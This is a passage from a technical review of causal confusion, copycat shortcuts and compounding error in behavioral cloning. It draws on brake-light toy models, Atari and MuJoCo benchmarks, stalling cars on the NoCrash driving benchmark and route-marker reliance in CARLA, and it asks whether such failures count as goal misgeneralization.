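Causal inference distinguishes between observing a value and setting it. The probability p(brake | light on) is how often the expert brakes in recorded moments when the light is on. The probability p(brake | do(light on)) is how often the expert would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand, whatever was happening on the road. In the graph, the do() operation deletes every arrow into the light, so the light no longer depends on the earlier braking.

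A small model shows how far apart these probabilities can be. Suppose there is a hazard on the road half of the time, and at each step the situation changes with probability 0.001. The expert brakes exactly when there is a hazard, and the light shows whether the car braked at the previous step. Then

p(brake | light on) = 0.999

p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.5

A clone that follows the brake light acts differently from the expert on one recorded step in a thousand. When the clone drives, the light shows the clone's previous action, so the clone repeats that action forever. If it takes over from the expert, it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average in the first 100 steps, and in the long run it is wrong half the time. The sequence-prediction problem that Ross and colleagues used to illustrate compounding errors gave the same 4.7 because it has the same structure, so causal confusion and compounding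 error are the same failure in this model.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that a policy will be robust to any shift in the states it encounters if it reproduces p(action | do(state)), which describes how the expert would act if someone intervened to set the state. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a model can correctly predict the expert's response to every such intervention only if it has the right causal graph, meaning that it correctly identifies which components of the state influence the expert.

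### Giving the clone the expert's previous action

To test whether clones get confused in this way, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number in the state, and in the games it was a small symbol on the screen. For comparison, the team trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with random noise in place of the extra number or with the screen unaltered. The demonstrations came from programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning.

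All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The clones that weren't given the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were given it either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never did as well. In Pong, the network given the previous action had lower validation loss but also lower reward, so choosing between the two networks by validation loss would have selected the worse player.

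A larger follow-up, *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021), found a smaller and less consistent effect. It cloned experts in 27 Atari games with and without the symbol. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%, the clones averaged 73.2% with the symbol and 82.0% without it. They scored lower with the symbol in 18 games but higher in eight, including Enduro and UpNDown, where de Haan and colleagues had found harm. The setups differed in several ways, including that Park and colleagues showed the clone a single frame, whereas de Haan and colleagues showed it two. A single frame doesn't show movement, so the previous action may sometimes have been useful.

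Park and colleagues also found a nuisance variable that no experimenter had added. Pong displays the score at the top of the screen, and a clone trained on the ordinary screen played poorly when they masked the score. A clone trained with the score masked could play with or without it. Masking the score intervenes directly on the cue, so this result is better evidence of what the clone relied on than a low reward alone.

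Researchers still use planted cues to test new methods. For example, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) adds action-dependent icons to driving-simulator frames. Researchers therefore know the correct diagnosis in advance, which they seldom do in practice.

### A driving network that sees its own path

For evidence from a more realistic setting, de Haan and colleagues cited *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). That paper's networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by imitating the game's own navigation system. They saw the view from the front of the car and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the drawing also showed where the car had recently been. The drawing either turned with the car or always had north at the top.

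| Overhead drawing | Shows the car's past path | Log loss on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

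De Haan and colleagues reproduce the two rows for the drawing that turns with the car. Both papers label the loss "perplexity", but Wang and colleagues describe it as a negative log likelihood. The loss of 0.989 without the history means the network gave the expert's action a probability of about 37% (a geometric average over the test data), and the loss of 0.834 with the history means about 43%. The network with the history predicted the expert better, but it drove only about half as far before the game's own driver had to step in, and it collided nearly twice as often.

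De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The pattern is what one would expect from causal confusion, and it appears with both types of drawing. It appeared even though Wang and colleagues had regularly disturbed the expert during recording so that the data would include recoveries. But nobody tested which cue the networks used, and the collision rates varied widely, with a reported spread of 5.72 around the 6.49 and 2.55 around the 3.38. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting to the expert's data.

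In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues added a road map instead of the history, and the network also drove worse, with 4.12 collisions per 100 m compared with 3.38. But the map did not improve prediction (the log loss rose slightly, from 0.989 to 1.010), and a road map hardly records the driver's last action. Extra inputs can evidently do harm for reasons other than causal confusion, so worse driving after adding an input is not enough to diagnose it.

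### Searching for the right causes

A standard method for finding the true causes from recordings failed when De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar. The method checks whether a component still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so none of the three would count as a cause. The method fails because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous step, so they add no information once that step is known.

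Their own remedy requires some experimentation. If a state has n components, and each may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues write a graph as a list G of n ones and zeros and train a single network f for all of them:

minimize E_G[ ℓ( f(X ⊙ G, G), A ) ]

Here X is the state, A is the expert's action, ℓ is the prediction loss and E_G is the average over randomly chosen graphs. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication component by component, so a zero in G blanks out that component. The network also receives G, which lets it distinguish a blanked component from one whose value happens to be zero. If the state had only two components, a pedestrian and the brake light, there would be four graphs, and the network would learn to predict braking from both components, from either one alone, and from neither.

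The second stage searches for the graph whose policy performs best when it is run. One way is to run the policy for some graph G through a whole episode, record the total reward and repeat with other graphs. The method fits a linear formula to the results, with one weight per component, and increasingly tries graphs that include the high-weight components. With 30 components, it estimates 30 weights instead of scoring about a billion graphs separately. If the expert is available, the method can instead query the expert in the states where the candidate policies disagree most and favor the graphs that best predict the expert's answers.

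In the simpler tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, selection by reward came close to the performance of clones without the planted cue after tens of episodes, and the team confirmed that it had picked the true causes. GAIL, a method that trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its runs from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match this on Hopper. Querying the expert closed only part of the gap, but took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach comparable rewards.

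The reward gives this method a direct measure of success at the task, which plain cloning lacks. The method finds the components that lead to the highest reward, which may differ from the ones the expert used.

The method also needs *disentangled* inputs, in which each component represents one separate thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three components with a random rotation, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. For the Atari games, they first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 components, which itself lowered performance somewhat. With these components, selection by reward recovered the remaining loss in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro. Expert queries were ineffective in the games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is only a rough guide to reward.

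Park and colleagues had less success with the method. Without the selection stage, it averaged 71.7% over their 27 games, slightly below plain cloning's 73.2%. Adding 100 episodes of selection in six of the games helped only a little. Their own method divides the screen into groups of similar-looking regions and randomly hides whole groups during training, so that the clone can't depend on any one object. It averaged 105.6% with the planted symbol, 32.4 points above plain cloning, but the gain was about the same without the symbol, at 32.9 points. The method may be countering natural nuisance variables such as the Pong score, as Park and colleagues believe, or it may be a good way to prevent overfitting.

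### Is there a confounder at all?

Spencer and colleagues accept that clones come to rely on their own previous actions, but they reject de Haan and colleagues' causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a *confounder*, a common cause that creates a misleading correlation between the current state and the expert's next action. By a standard criterion, the state and the action are unconfounded exactly when p(action | state) equals p(action | do(state)). Spencer and colleagues argue that this holds in the benchmark tasks because the clone observes all the relevant variables. Ordinary cloning would then find the right policy with unlimited data covering every state. They attribute the failures to limited data, or to a network that can't represent the expert, and say that feedback makes the resulting errors worse.

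The small model shows that this is partly a disagreement about what to condition on. Seeing the light on and setting it on give different answers (0.999 and 0.5) if we condition on the light alone, but the same answer if we condition on the complete state, which includes the hazard. If there is a hazard, the expert brakes regardless of whether the light is on or how it came on. De Haan and colleagues' formal argument is about the complete state, so Spencer and colleagues are right on this point. De Haan later seems to have come close to agreeing. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) write that the 2019 paper assumed a fully observed state, and they list Spencer and colleagues among those who discussed the same problem under another name.

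Even if nothing is confounded, limited data can lead a clone to follow the light. In the model, following the hazard and following the light give different actions only when a hazard has just appeared or gone away, which happens at one step in a thousand. A recording of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no such step, in which case the two rules fit the data equally well.

A limited network can fail in the same way even with unlimited data. Suppose the camera image always shows the hazard, but the network recognizes it correctly only 99% of the time. Braking for recognized hazards gives a held-out error of 1%, while braking when the brake light is on gives 0.1%. If the network can learn only these two rules, cloning will produce the brake-light rule, however many recordings are used. On the road, the brake-light rule is wrong half the time, while the hazard rule is still wrong only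 1% of the time.

### What the three regimes imply for the brake light

The three regimes from the first section indicate how much the expert's recordings can help with such a failure. Spencer and colleagues separate the middle regime from the hard one by a number C, the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does.

In the middle regime, which they call Goldilocks, C is finite, and the clone's expected cost satisfies

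J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + min(T·C·u·ε, T²ε)

with T, u and ε as in the earlier bounds. In the hard regime, C is infinite, only the quadratic bound remains, and somebody has to ask the expert for more labels.

The network that recognizes hazards 99% of the time belongs to the middle regime. In the long run, a clone that follows the light faces a hazard with the light off on a quarter of all steps. The expert faces one on only one step in 2,000, just after a hazard appears. So C is 500, and with u = 1 and ε = 0.001 the first term is T/2, which is also how many mistakes the clone actually makes in the long run. A finite C therefore rules out quadratic growth over long runs but doesn't guarantee that a clone is safe.

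It does make a remedy possible without new labels. Spencer and colleagues propose running the clone in a simulator to see which states it visits, then giving more weight to the expert's recorded steps in states the clone visits more often. In the model, the steps just after a hazard appears would count up to 500 times as much. With these weights, the light rule has an error of 50% and the hazard rule still has 1%, so training would now select the hazard rule without any search over causal graphs.

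The remedy works only if the recordings contain those few steps. If the camera always captured the light after the driver had reacted, the light and the braking would agree in every frame, and no reweighting could separate the two rules. The case for ordinary cloning also assumes that the data cover every state, and that assumption would be false.

### Where the two accounts really disagree

Both sides agree that some clones rely on traces of their previous action, that held-out error doesn't reveal this, and that acting on such a cue changes later inputs. DAgger's success doesn't favor either account. Its labels correct covariate shift, but many also come from situations where the cue no longer matches the right action, so they also expose the cue as a false cause.

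The theoretical results are compatible too. De Haan and colleagues prove that a model needs the right graph to predict the expert's response to every possible setting of the state. Spencer and colleagues require good predictions only in the states the clone will reach. A clone could meet this weaker requirement with the wrong graph and would fail only if someone later changed the conditions, for instance by installing a faulty brake-light bulb.

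The clearest conflict is over the experiments. Spencer and colleagues report that with better optimization and different networks, plain cloning does reasonably well on tasks where earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', had found it weak. They also tested adding the previous action to the input, with 25 demonstrations per task. In MountainCar this did no harm. The average reward was −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, compared with the expert's −99.6. This counts against the claim that the extra input makes MountainCar inherently hard to clone.

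In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 when the clone saw its previous action, and the spread between runs more than doubled. Ant, a four-legged robot, also did worse on average, but the results varied so widely that the difference may be chance. Spencer and colleagues report Hopper results only for the version without the previous action, and no results for Atari games. Their results show that good training can remove the problem in some tasks, but they don't overturn the finding that the extra input can do harm.

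The dispute over names continues. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that earlier work blamed covariate shift rather than causal confusion, and they describe a new case. A large robot model proposes an action, and a small network adds a correction that it learns from moments when a human operator takes over. Its training target is the operator's action minus the proposed action. If the small network also receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel the proposal exactly and then has to learn the operator's whole action by itself.

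In a simulated task where a robot places a pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. With the correction, success rose to 95.0%, but it fell to 40.0% when the small network also received the proposed action as input.

Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion and prove that no amount of data removes the shortcut. They show that learning the correction is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. A perfect clone would do the task well. They explain that the harm arises because a small network can't learn to clone the operator from only a few takeovers. Despite the different name, their explanation is close to the diagnosis by Spencer and colleagues.

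### When the expert knows something the clone can't see

Spencer and colleagues concede that the causal account is right when something hidden from the clone influences both the expert's actions and the clone's inputs. Cloning then performs poorly even with unlimited data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light as such a case, modeling the hazard as an unobserved variable that makes the expert brake and turns on the light. This model is right if the camera doesn't capture the hazard. If the camera captures it but the network fails to recognize it, the problem is the network's limitations. The clone might behave the same way in both cases, but a better network would help only in the second.

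Vuorio and colleagues give an example with five slot machine arms, one of which is special. The expert knows which one it is and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The special arm pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The clone sees only the past pulls and payouts. In the expert's recordings, each pull of an arm multiplies the odds that it is special by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each failure to pay out divides those odds by 3.

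A perfectly trained clone applies the same calculation to its own pulls. If it pulls an arm at random and wins nothing, the calculation still gives a factor of 6/3 = 2 in favor of that arm, so the clone becomes more likely to pull it again. But its choice of arm carried no information, since the clone didn't know which arm was special. The correct calculation uses only the payouts as evidence and treats the clone's own actions as interventions, in the sense of do(). More demonstrations from the expert would not correct the mistake, because the faulty rule is the best predictor of the expert's next pull.

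Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove a more severe limit in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a context that the expert knew but the recordings omit, and whose frequencies may be different when the learner acts. If the context does not affect how the state changes, two expert policies can fit the recordings equally well even though each is the best possible under one reward function and the worst possible under another. This can happen even if the learner sees the context when it acts.

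Hidden confounders and compounding errors can affect the same system. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to walk through mazes. The expert saw which way its body was facing, while the imitator had only a compass that a hidden wind disturbed. Imitation methods that used every input, including the compass, succeeded close to 0% of the time. When Tagor and colleagues restricted cloning to inputs that a causal diagram marked as safe, a four-legged robot reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze (about 300 steps per successful run) and 71.2% in a large one (about 700 steps). A humanoid robot, whose successful runs took more than 1,000 steps, reached only 30.8%.

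Tagor and colleagues attribute this decline to small errors that carried the robots away from the demonstrated paths, although a humanoid is also harder to control. Removing the misleading input was necessary in their mazes, but it did not solve the ordinary problem of drift.

### Does the clone want the light on?

The four questions from the first section give a fairly clear result for the clone that follows the light.

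The imitator in the example may still be competent in other ways, since a car that brakes at the wrong times may still steer well. The benchmark experiments can't show whether competence survives because they report only total rewards, and a low reward in Hopper could result from anything from an odd gait to an immediate fall.

**Is there a non-trivial task that the clone still does well?** The clone does the task "brake exactly when the light is on" perfectly, but that task is trivial. When the clone is driving, the light only repeats its last action, so any policy that never changes its action also does the task without error, even if the car never brakes or never moves. By contrast, a ruler in a photograph exists independently of the classifier that detects it.

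The clone of the small model doesn't return to a target after a disturbance. If somebody switches the light on for one step, the clone brakes, which keeps the light on, so it goes on braking. If somebody switches the light off for one step, it stops braking and doesn't start again. A system with the goal of keeping the light on would start braking again. If the bulb failed, that system might try something else, while the clone would never brake.

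**Could light tuning make a clone do the intended task?** De Haan and colleagues get a good policy by changing a few entries in G, without altering the network's weights. But they had trained that network on every possible combination of inputs, so its success shows that the demonstrations contained enough information to learn the task, not that an ordinary clone already had the skill. Tens of thousands of DAgger labels for Hopper would be hard to call light tuning.

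Based on these answers, the brake-light clone has learned a shortcut rather than a wrong goal. The main reason is that the feedback loop makes the brake light a reflection of the clone's own braking, which gives the clone nothing external to pursue.

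## The car that stops and does not start again

A speed reading can give a clone information about what it has just done, as a brake light on the dashboard can. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks that received a single camera image, the car's current speed and a command such as "turn right". They included the speed because a still image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, and a network without this information can't learn when to accelerate or brake.

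In the training drives, a car standing at a red light is almost always still standing there a moment later. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and in the tests some cars stopped and never started again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem* and regard it as a case of causal confusion. Measurements are available for this problem, but not for the brake-light example.

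### Stalled cars on the NoCrash benchmark

The team built NoCrash, a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA, to study such failures. A car has to drive 25 routes through an empty town, then the same 25 in regular traffic and again in dense traffic. It completes a route if it arrives within a time limit and without a collision above a set strength. Running a red light doesn't end the attempt, but the team counted violations separately. A program that knew the position of every vehicle and pedestrian drove the demonstrations in one town and four kinds of weather. The tests added a second town and two more kinds of weather.

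Codevilla and colleagues counted an inertia failure if a car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. They report that these failures became more common as the networks trained on more data. They show the rates only in graphs, but they also list how often cars ran out of time, which includes the stalled cars. The figures below are for the empty town, where a car has no traffic to wait for.

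| Town | Weather | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Time-outs, 10 hours | Time-outs, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Training | New | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New | Training | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New | New | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

On empty roads, when both the town and the weather were new, training on ten times as much data cut the success rate from 91% to 55%, and time-outs account for the whole drop. In regular traffic under the same conditions, time-outs rose from 6% to 28%. In the other empty-road conditions, the extra data made little difference or helped, so more data doesn't always mean more stalling. Oddly, the 10-hour network did much better in the new town when the weather was also new than when only the town was.

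Chance in training may explain some of this. The team compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. One often hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger and ran out of time more often. The demonstrations evidently don't determine how readily a clone stops.

Codevilla and colleagues suggest that more data can hurt because most driving is repetitive, so a larger dataset adds few of the rare moments that a clone most needs in training. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found a similar effect without any such imbalance when they cloned a program that moves a simulated robot arm in a human-like way. On two tasks, training on 30,000 or 50,000 demonstrations gave slightly but significantly worse results than training on 10,000 from the same distribution. The same effect appeared in networks four times as large, and Park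 and Levine have no definite explanation for it.

To reduce inertia, Codevilla and colleagues gave the network a second output that predicts the car's speed from the image. Both outputs share the same image-processing layers, so training makes those layers detect visible signs of how fast an expert would be going, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. The driving output can then depend less on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still stalled, and because these are overall success rates, part of the gain may come from better vision rather than less inertia.

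### A rule that is right 95% of the time

Suppose an expert alternates between driving and braking and switches with probability 0.05 at each step. A clone that repeats the last action matches the expert on 95% of the recorded steps, because the last action in a recording is the expert's. In a rollout the last action is the clone's own, so the clone never switches. It agrees with the expert whenever the expert has switched an even number of times since the clone took over. After k steps, the probability of this is

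½(1 + 0.9ᵏ)

where 0.9 is 1 − 2 × 0.05. Agreement is 95% after one step, 67% after ten and 56% after twenty, and it approaches 50%. Over the first 100 steps the clone makes about 45.5 mistakes on average, whereas its held-out error of 5% might lead one to expect five.

This is the brake-light model with a faster-changing road. On recorded data, the clone errs on exactly the steps where the expert switches actions. Engineers who suspect this failure can check for it by computing the held-out error on those steps alone, without letting the policy drive.

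A clone that followed only this rule would keep the car in whichever state it started, so a moving car would drive on forever, through red lights and into obstacles. Real clones also respond to the camera image, so sooner or later something makes them brake. While the car moves, it keeps getting new images, any of which may trigger a stop. Once it stands on an empty road, the image hardly changes, and a network without randomness gives the same output for the same input, so the car tends to stay stopped.

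In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) report measurements that fit this account. In new weather, their baseline network stalled about twice as often on empty roads as in traffic. They suggest that the movement of other vehicles can prompt a stalled car to start moving again.

### The copycat problem

Policies that receive a short history of observations can fail in the same way. Engineers add history because a single observation often omits information such as the speed of the car ahead. Several teams had found that the extra frames improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but made the policy perform worse when it acted. Wen, Lin and colleagues proposed in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that this happens when the expert's actions change slowly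 and the history reveals the previous action, so copying that action is an easy way to predict well. They call this the *copycat problem*. For example, when a driver waits at a red light and starts on green, a policy that repeats the previous action predicts every action correctly except the one that starts the car.

They tested the idea on six simulated robots and hid everything except the joint positions, so a single frame showed no movement. For each robot, they trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine. On all six robots, the clones that saw two frames were easier to predict than the experts. For the two-legged Walker2d, the squared error in predicting the clone's actions was about a fifth of the error in predicting the expert's.

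What the robots did looks like copying. One Walker2d clone fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some clones trained to control HalfCheetah, a running robot, never moved from their resting position. The clones' predictability alone doesn't prove copying, because training on squared error also averages out random variation in the expert's actions, which makes a clone more predictable.

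### Removing the previous action from the features

Wen and colleagues propose a remedy that uses three networks. An encoder E turns the frames into a list of features e, and a decoder F predicts the next action aₜ from those features. An adversary D is trained to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the same features, while the encoder is trained to make D fail.

If the adversary received only the features, this would remove too much. The previous and next actions are usually almost the same, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of the information about the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. Features now help the adversary only if they contain information about the previous action that the next action does not provide. In the example with the 5% switching rate, the two actions differ only on the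 switching steps, so the pressure on the encoder comes from those steps. The objective penalizes features that record "was braking" when the expert is about to drive, but not features that record a green light.

The full objective, which E and F minimize and D maximizes, is the average over the demonstrations of

ℓ(F(e), aₜ) + λ·KL − α·ℓ(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

Here ℓ(F(e), aₜ) is the ordinary cloning loss, and ℓ(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁) is the adversary's prediction error. The encoder adds noise to its features, and μ is their value before the noise. The KL term measures how far the noisy features are from pure noise. It penalizes all the information the encoder passes on, so it discourages other superfluous details too. The constants λ and α set the relative weights of the terms.

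The table shows the average reward per episode. The experts saw the full state, including velocities.

| Robot | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
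| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

The remedy did better than plain two-frame cloning for every robot, though only slightly for Humanoid, and it needed no practice runs or further help from the expert. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did much better than the remedy on Walker2d (2,170) and about equally well on Hopper (1,120). Even without the remedy, a second frame helped five of the six robots, so history was useful in these tasks, although copying reduced the benefit.

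Choosing a policy by its held-out error would have meant picking the wrong one. On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the KL term had more than ten times the plain clone's error on test demonstrations (0.0095 vs. 0.0009) but earned more than twice its reward (683 vs. 293). Wen and colleagues say the improvement was not yet significant for policies that use camera images, as driving clones do.

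### Stalls with a different cause

A policy can avoid stalling by using more throttle, but then it tends to hit more cars. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) therefore argue that researchers should measure stalls and collisions together. Their method compresses an overhead view of the road into 128 variables, keeps the two whose past values help predict the expert's speed, and sets the car's speed from those two alone. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced stalls by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%.

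Cultrera and colleagues gave their network information about why the expert stopped. The first stage learns from simulator labels whether the expert was stopping for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and a later stage uses this result to operate the controls. In NoCrash's training town and weather, adding the first stage cut inertia failures from 17% to 1% on empty roads and from 16% to 6% in dense traffic. The share of red lights that the car ran also fell, from 38% to 14%, so the improvement did not come from simply making the car more likely to accelerate.

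The team then examined 50 episodes in which the improved car still got stuck at a traffic light. In 56% of the cases where the light was green, the part of the image that the network attended to most closely resembled training images of red lights. In another 18% it resembled a pedestrian crossing. Cultrera and colleagues conclude that some apparent inertia is a failure of vision. The car mistakes a green light for a red one, then responds correctly to a red light by waiting. Measuring how long a car stands still can't distinguish this failure from the speed shortcut, and the two need different fixes.

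### Is "stay still" a goal?

Attributing the goal "stay still" to a stalled car doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' requirement of a non-trivial task, because an empty parked car achieves that goal just as perfectly. The attribution may also fail under a disturbance, as it did for the brake-light clone. If somebody got the car rolling, a policy that repeats its last action would keep driving.

"Avoid collisions" is a more demanding candidate goal, and the network trained on 100 hours of data did not drive with excessive caution. In the new town and weather, it hit fewer vehicles and pedestrians than the network trained on 10 hours, but it still hit a vehicle or pedestrian on 43% of its routes in dense traffic. On empty roads it ran 78% of the red lights, compared with 64% for the 10-hour network.

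That leaves a strong case for a plain capability failure. The car fails to reach its destination, and standing in the road until time runs out doesn't accomplish any other difficult task.

The best reply is that the car has not lost any skill. It drove competently to the place where it stopped. The same 100-hour network completed 96% of the empty-road routes in familiar conditions, and fewer than 3% of its empty-road routes in the new town and weather ended in a collision. If passing traffic can get the car moving again, it hardly needs to relearn how to drive. The label could also lead an engineer to collect more of the same driving data to teach the "missing" skill. In the NoCrash experiments, adding more of that data sometimes made stalling much more common.

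The reply is convincing about the car's skills, but goal misgeneralization also requires a goal, and nobody has identified a non-trivial one for the stalled car. Judged by the car's behavior, the stall is a capability failure, and when the speed reading causes it, the underlying fault is a shortcut. When the car stops for a red light that isn't there, it really does lack a capability, which is reliable vision.

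### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) still lists copying the expert's previous action and relying on the car's own motion among the known shortcuts of learned planners. These shortcuts have lasted partly because popular tests reward them. On nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, removing the camera input barely changes planners' scores, according to earlier work cited in *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026).

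Newer benchmarks are designed to close this loophole. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that NAVSIM excludes scenes that a planner could nearly solve by keeping a constant velocity. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) adds destinations to recorded scenes from Waymo's data, so that the same second of past motion leads to several correct routes and extrapolating it can't be right for all of them.

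*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that most imitation models don't receive the car's own speed, acceleration and steering angle. One leading model, Diffusion Planner, scores nearly 10 percentage points lower when it gets additional inputs of this kind. Such inputs help the paper's own planner, which trains by reinforcement learning in replayed traffic, where its own actions affect what happens next. It earns reward for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed. On one nuPlan test, this method scored 90 out of 100, while plain cloning with the same network scored 54. A speed reading therefore isn't harmful in itself and can help a policy that has practiced driving with it.

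A car's own angle on the road can also make it go when it should wait. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), researchers rotated a simulated car in front of an obstacle while oncoming traffic blocked the way around. In all four scenarios, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car had turned about 10 to 15 degrees. In the demonstrations, a car at that angle had presumably already begun to overtake.

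*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) builds on a planner with a similar fault. It often pulled away from a standstill before the human driver did. Seven years after NoCrash, Shu, Hong and Guo still relied on hand-written rules to hold a standing car and decide when to release it, and with these rules they won one track of a 2026 driving competition. In their tests on 3,625 scenes, a basic set of such safeguards reduced the number in which the car left the road or had an at-fault collision from 103 to 90. But it also lowered the average score from 0.936 to 0.924, because held cars fell behind human drivers who had set off. A fuller version of the system lets a held car creep forward by up to 3.5 meters if a detector finds at least 8 meters of free road. On 541 starts from a standstill, this rule raised the average score from 0.539 to 0.686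 and made no scene worse.

Short simulations are poorly suited to finding cars that stop and never start again. The scenes in that competition last 5 seconds, while NoCrash counts a stop as inertia only after 8 seconds. A late start can also show up as a crash if the other vehicles replay recorded movements. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the openpilot system, reports that when a car stops on time but sets off late, the replayed car behind runs into it.

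More data may not solve the copycat problem either. When Park and Levine gave their robot-arm policies the preceding 24 steps as well as the current one, the policies fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse. This happened even with a constant stream of new demonstrations, so it can't be explained by a shortage of data, one of the causes Spencer and colleagues proposed for such failures. The policies may have copied their last action, or the longer input may have made them more likely to end up in unfamiliar situations, but Park and Levine don't determine which.

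## Driving policies that steer toward the next route marker

The stalled car relied on a speed reading that reflected its own last action. Driving policies in the same simulator, CARLA, also rely on a cue that their actions can't alter, the map position of the next route marker, and it often helps them. CARLA describes a route as a list of these markers, which the driving literature calls *target points*. They lie in the center of the lane, about 30 m apart on average, and the policy receives the coordinates of the next one relative to the car.

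In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked why the leading CARLA policies drove as far as they did. The policies completed most of each test route, about 1.5 km long, even though they had learned from fixed recordings, without practice or shifted images to teach recovery, and small steering errors should have compounded. They recovered by steering toward the route markers. The expert always drives through these markers, so heading for the nearest one usually predicts the expert's path well. A policy that still heads for the marker after drifting ends up back in the center of the lane.

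### Markers compared with commands

To measure this effect, Jaeger and colleagues trained several versions of TransFuser, a standard driving network that combines a camera image with laser measurements. One version received the next marker. Others received a command such as "turn right at the next intersection", which gives the direction but not the position of the lane. One of the command versions also trained on images from a shifted and rotated camera, an established way to teach a clone to recover. The team repeated the comparison with AIM, a simpler network without laser data.

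The team ran the tests in two towns it had kept out of training. A route deviation means the car took a wrong turn or ended up more than 30 m from its lane. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction.

| Network | Navigation input | Route completion | Route deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Command | 56% | 0.86 | 32 |
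| TransFuser | Command, with shifted training images | 54% | 0.99 | 35 |
| TransFuser | Marker | 84% | 0.00 | 39 |
| AIM | Command | 50% | 0.96 | 27 |
| AIM | Marker | 86% | 0.00 | 26 |

With markers, TransFuser completed 84% of the route on average instead of 56%, and it never deviated. Shifted images did not eliminate this difference. AIM gained even more, so the effect doesn't depend on one network design. But its driving score did not improve, probably because a car that gets further has more opportunities to commit infractions.

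The comparison changes two things at once, because a marker shows both the position of the lane center and exactly which road the car should take. Some of the deviations with commands may therefore have been wrong turns rather than drift.

### Pushing the car out of its lane

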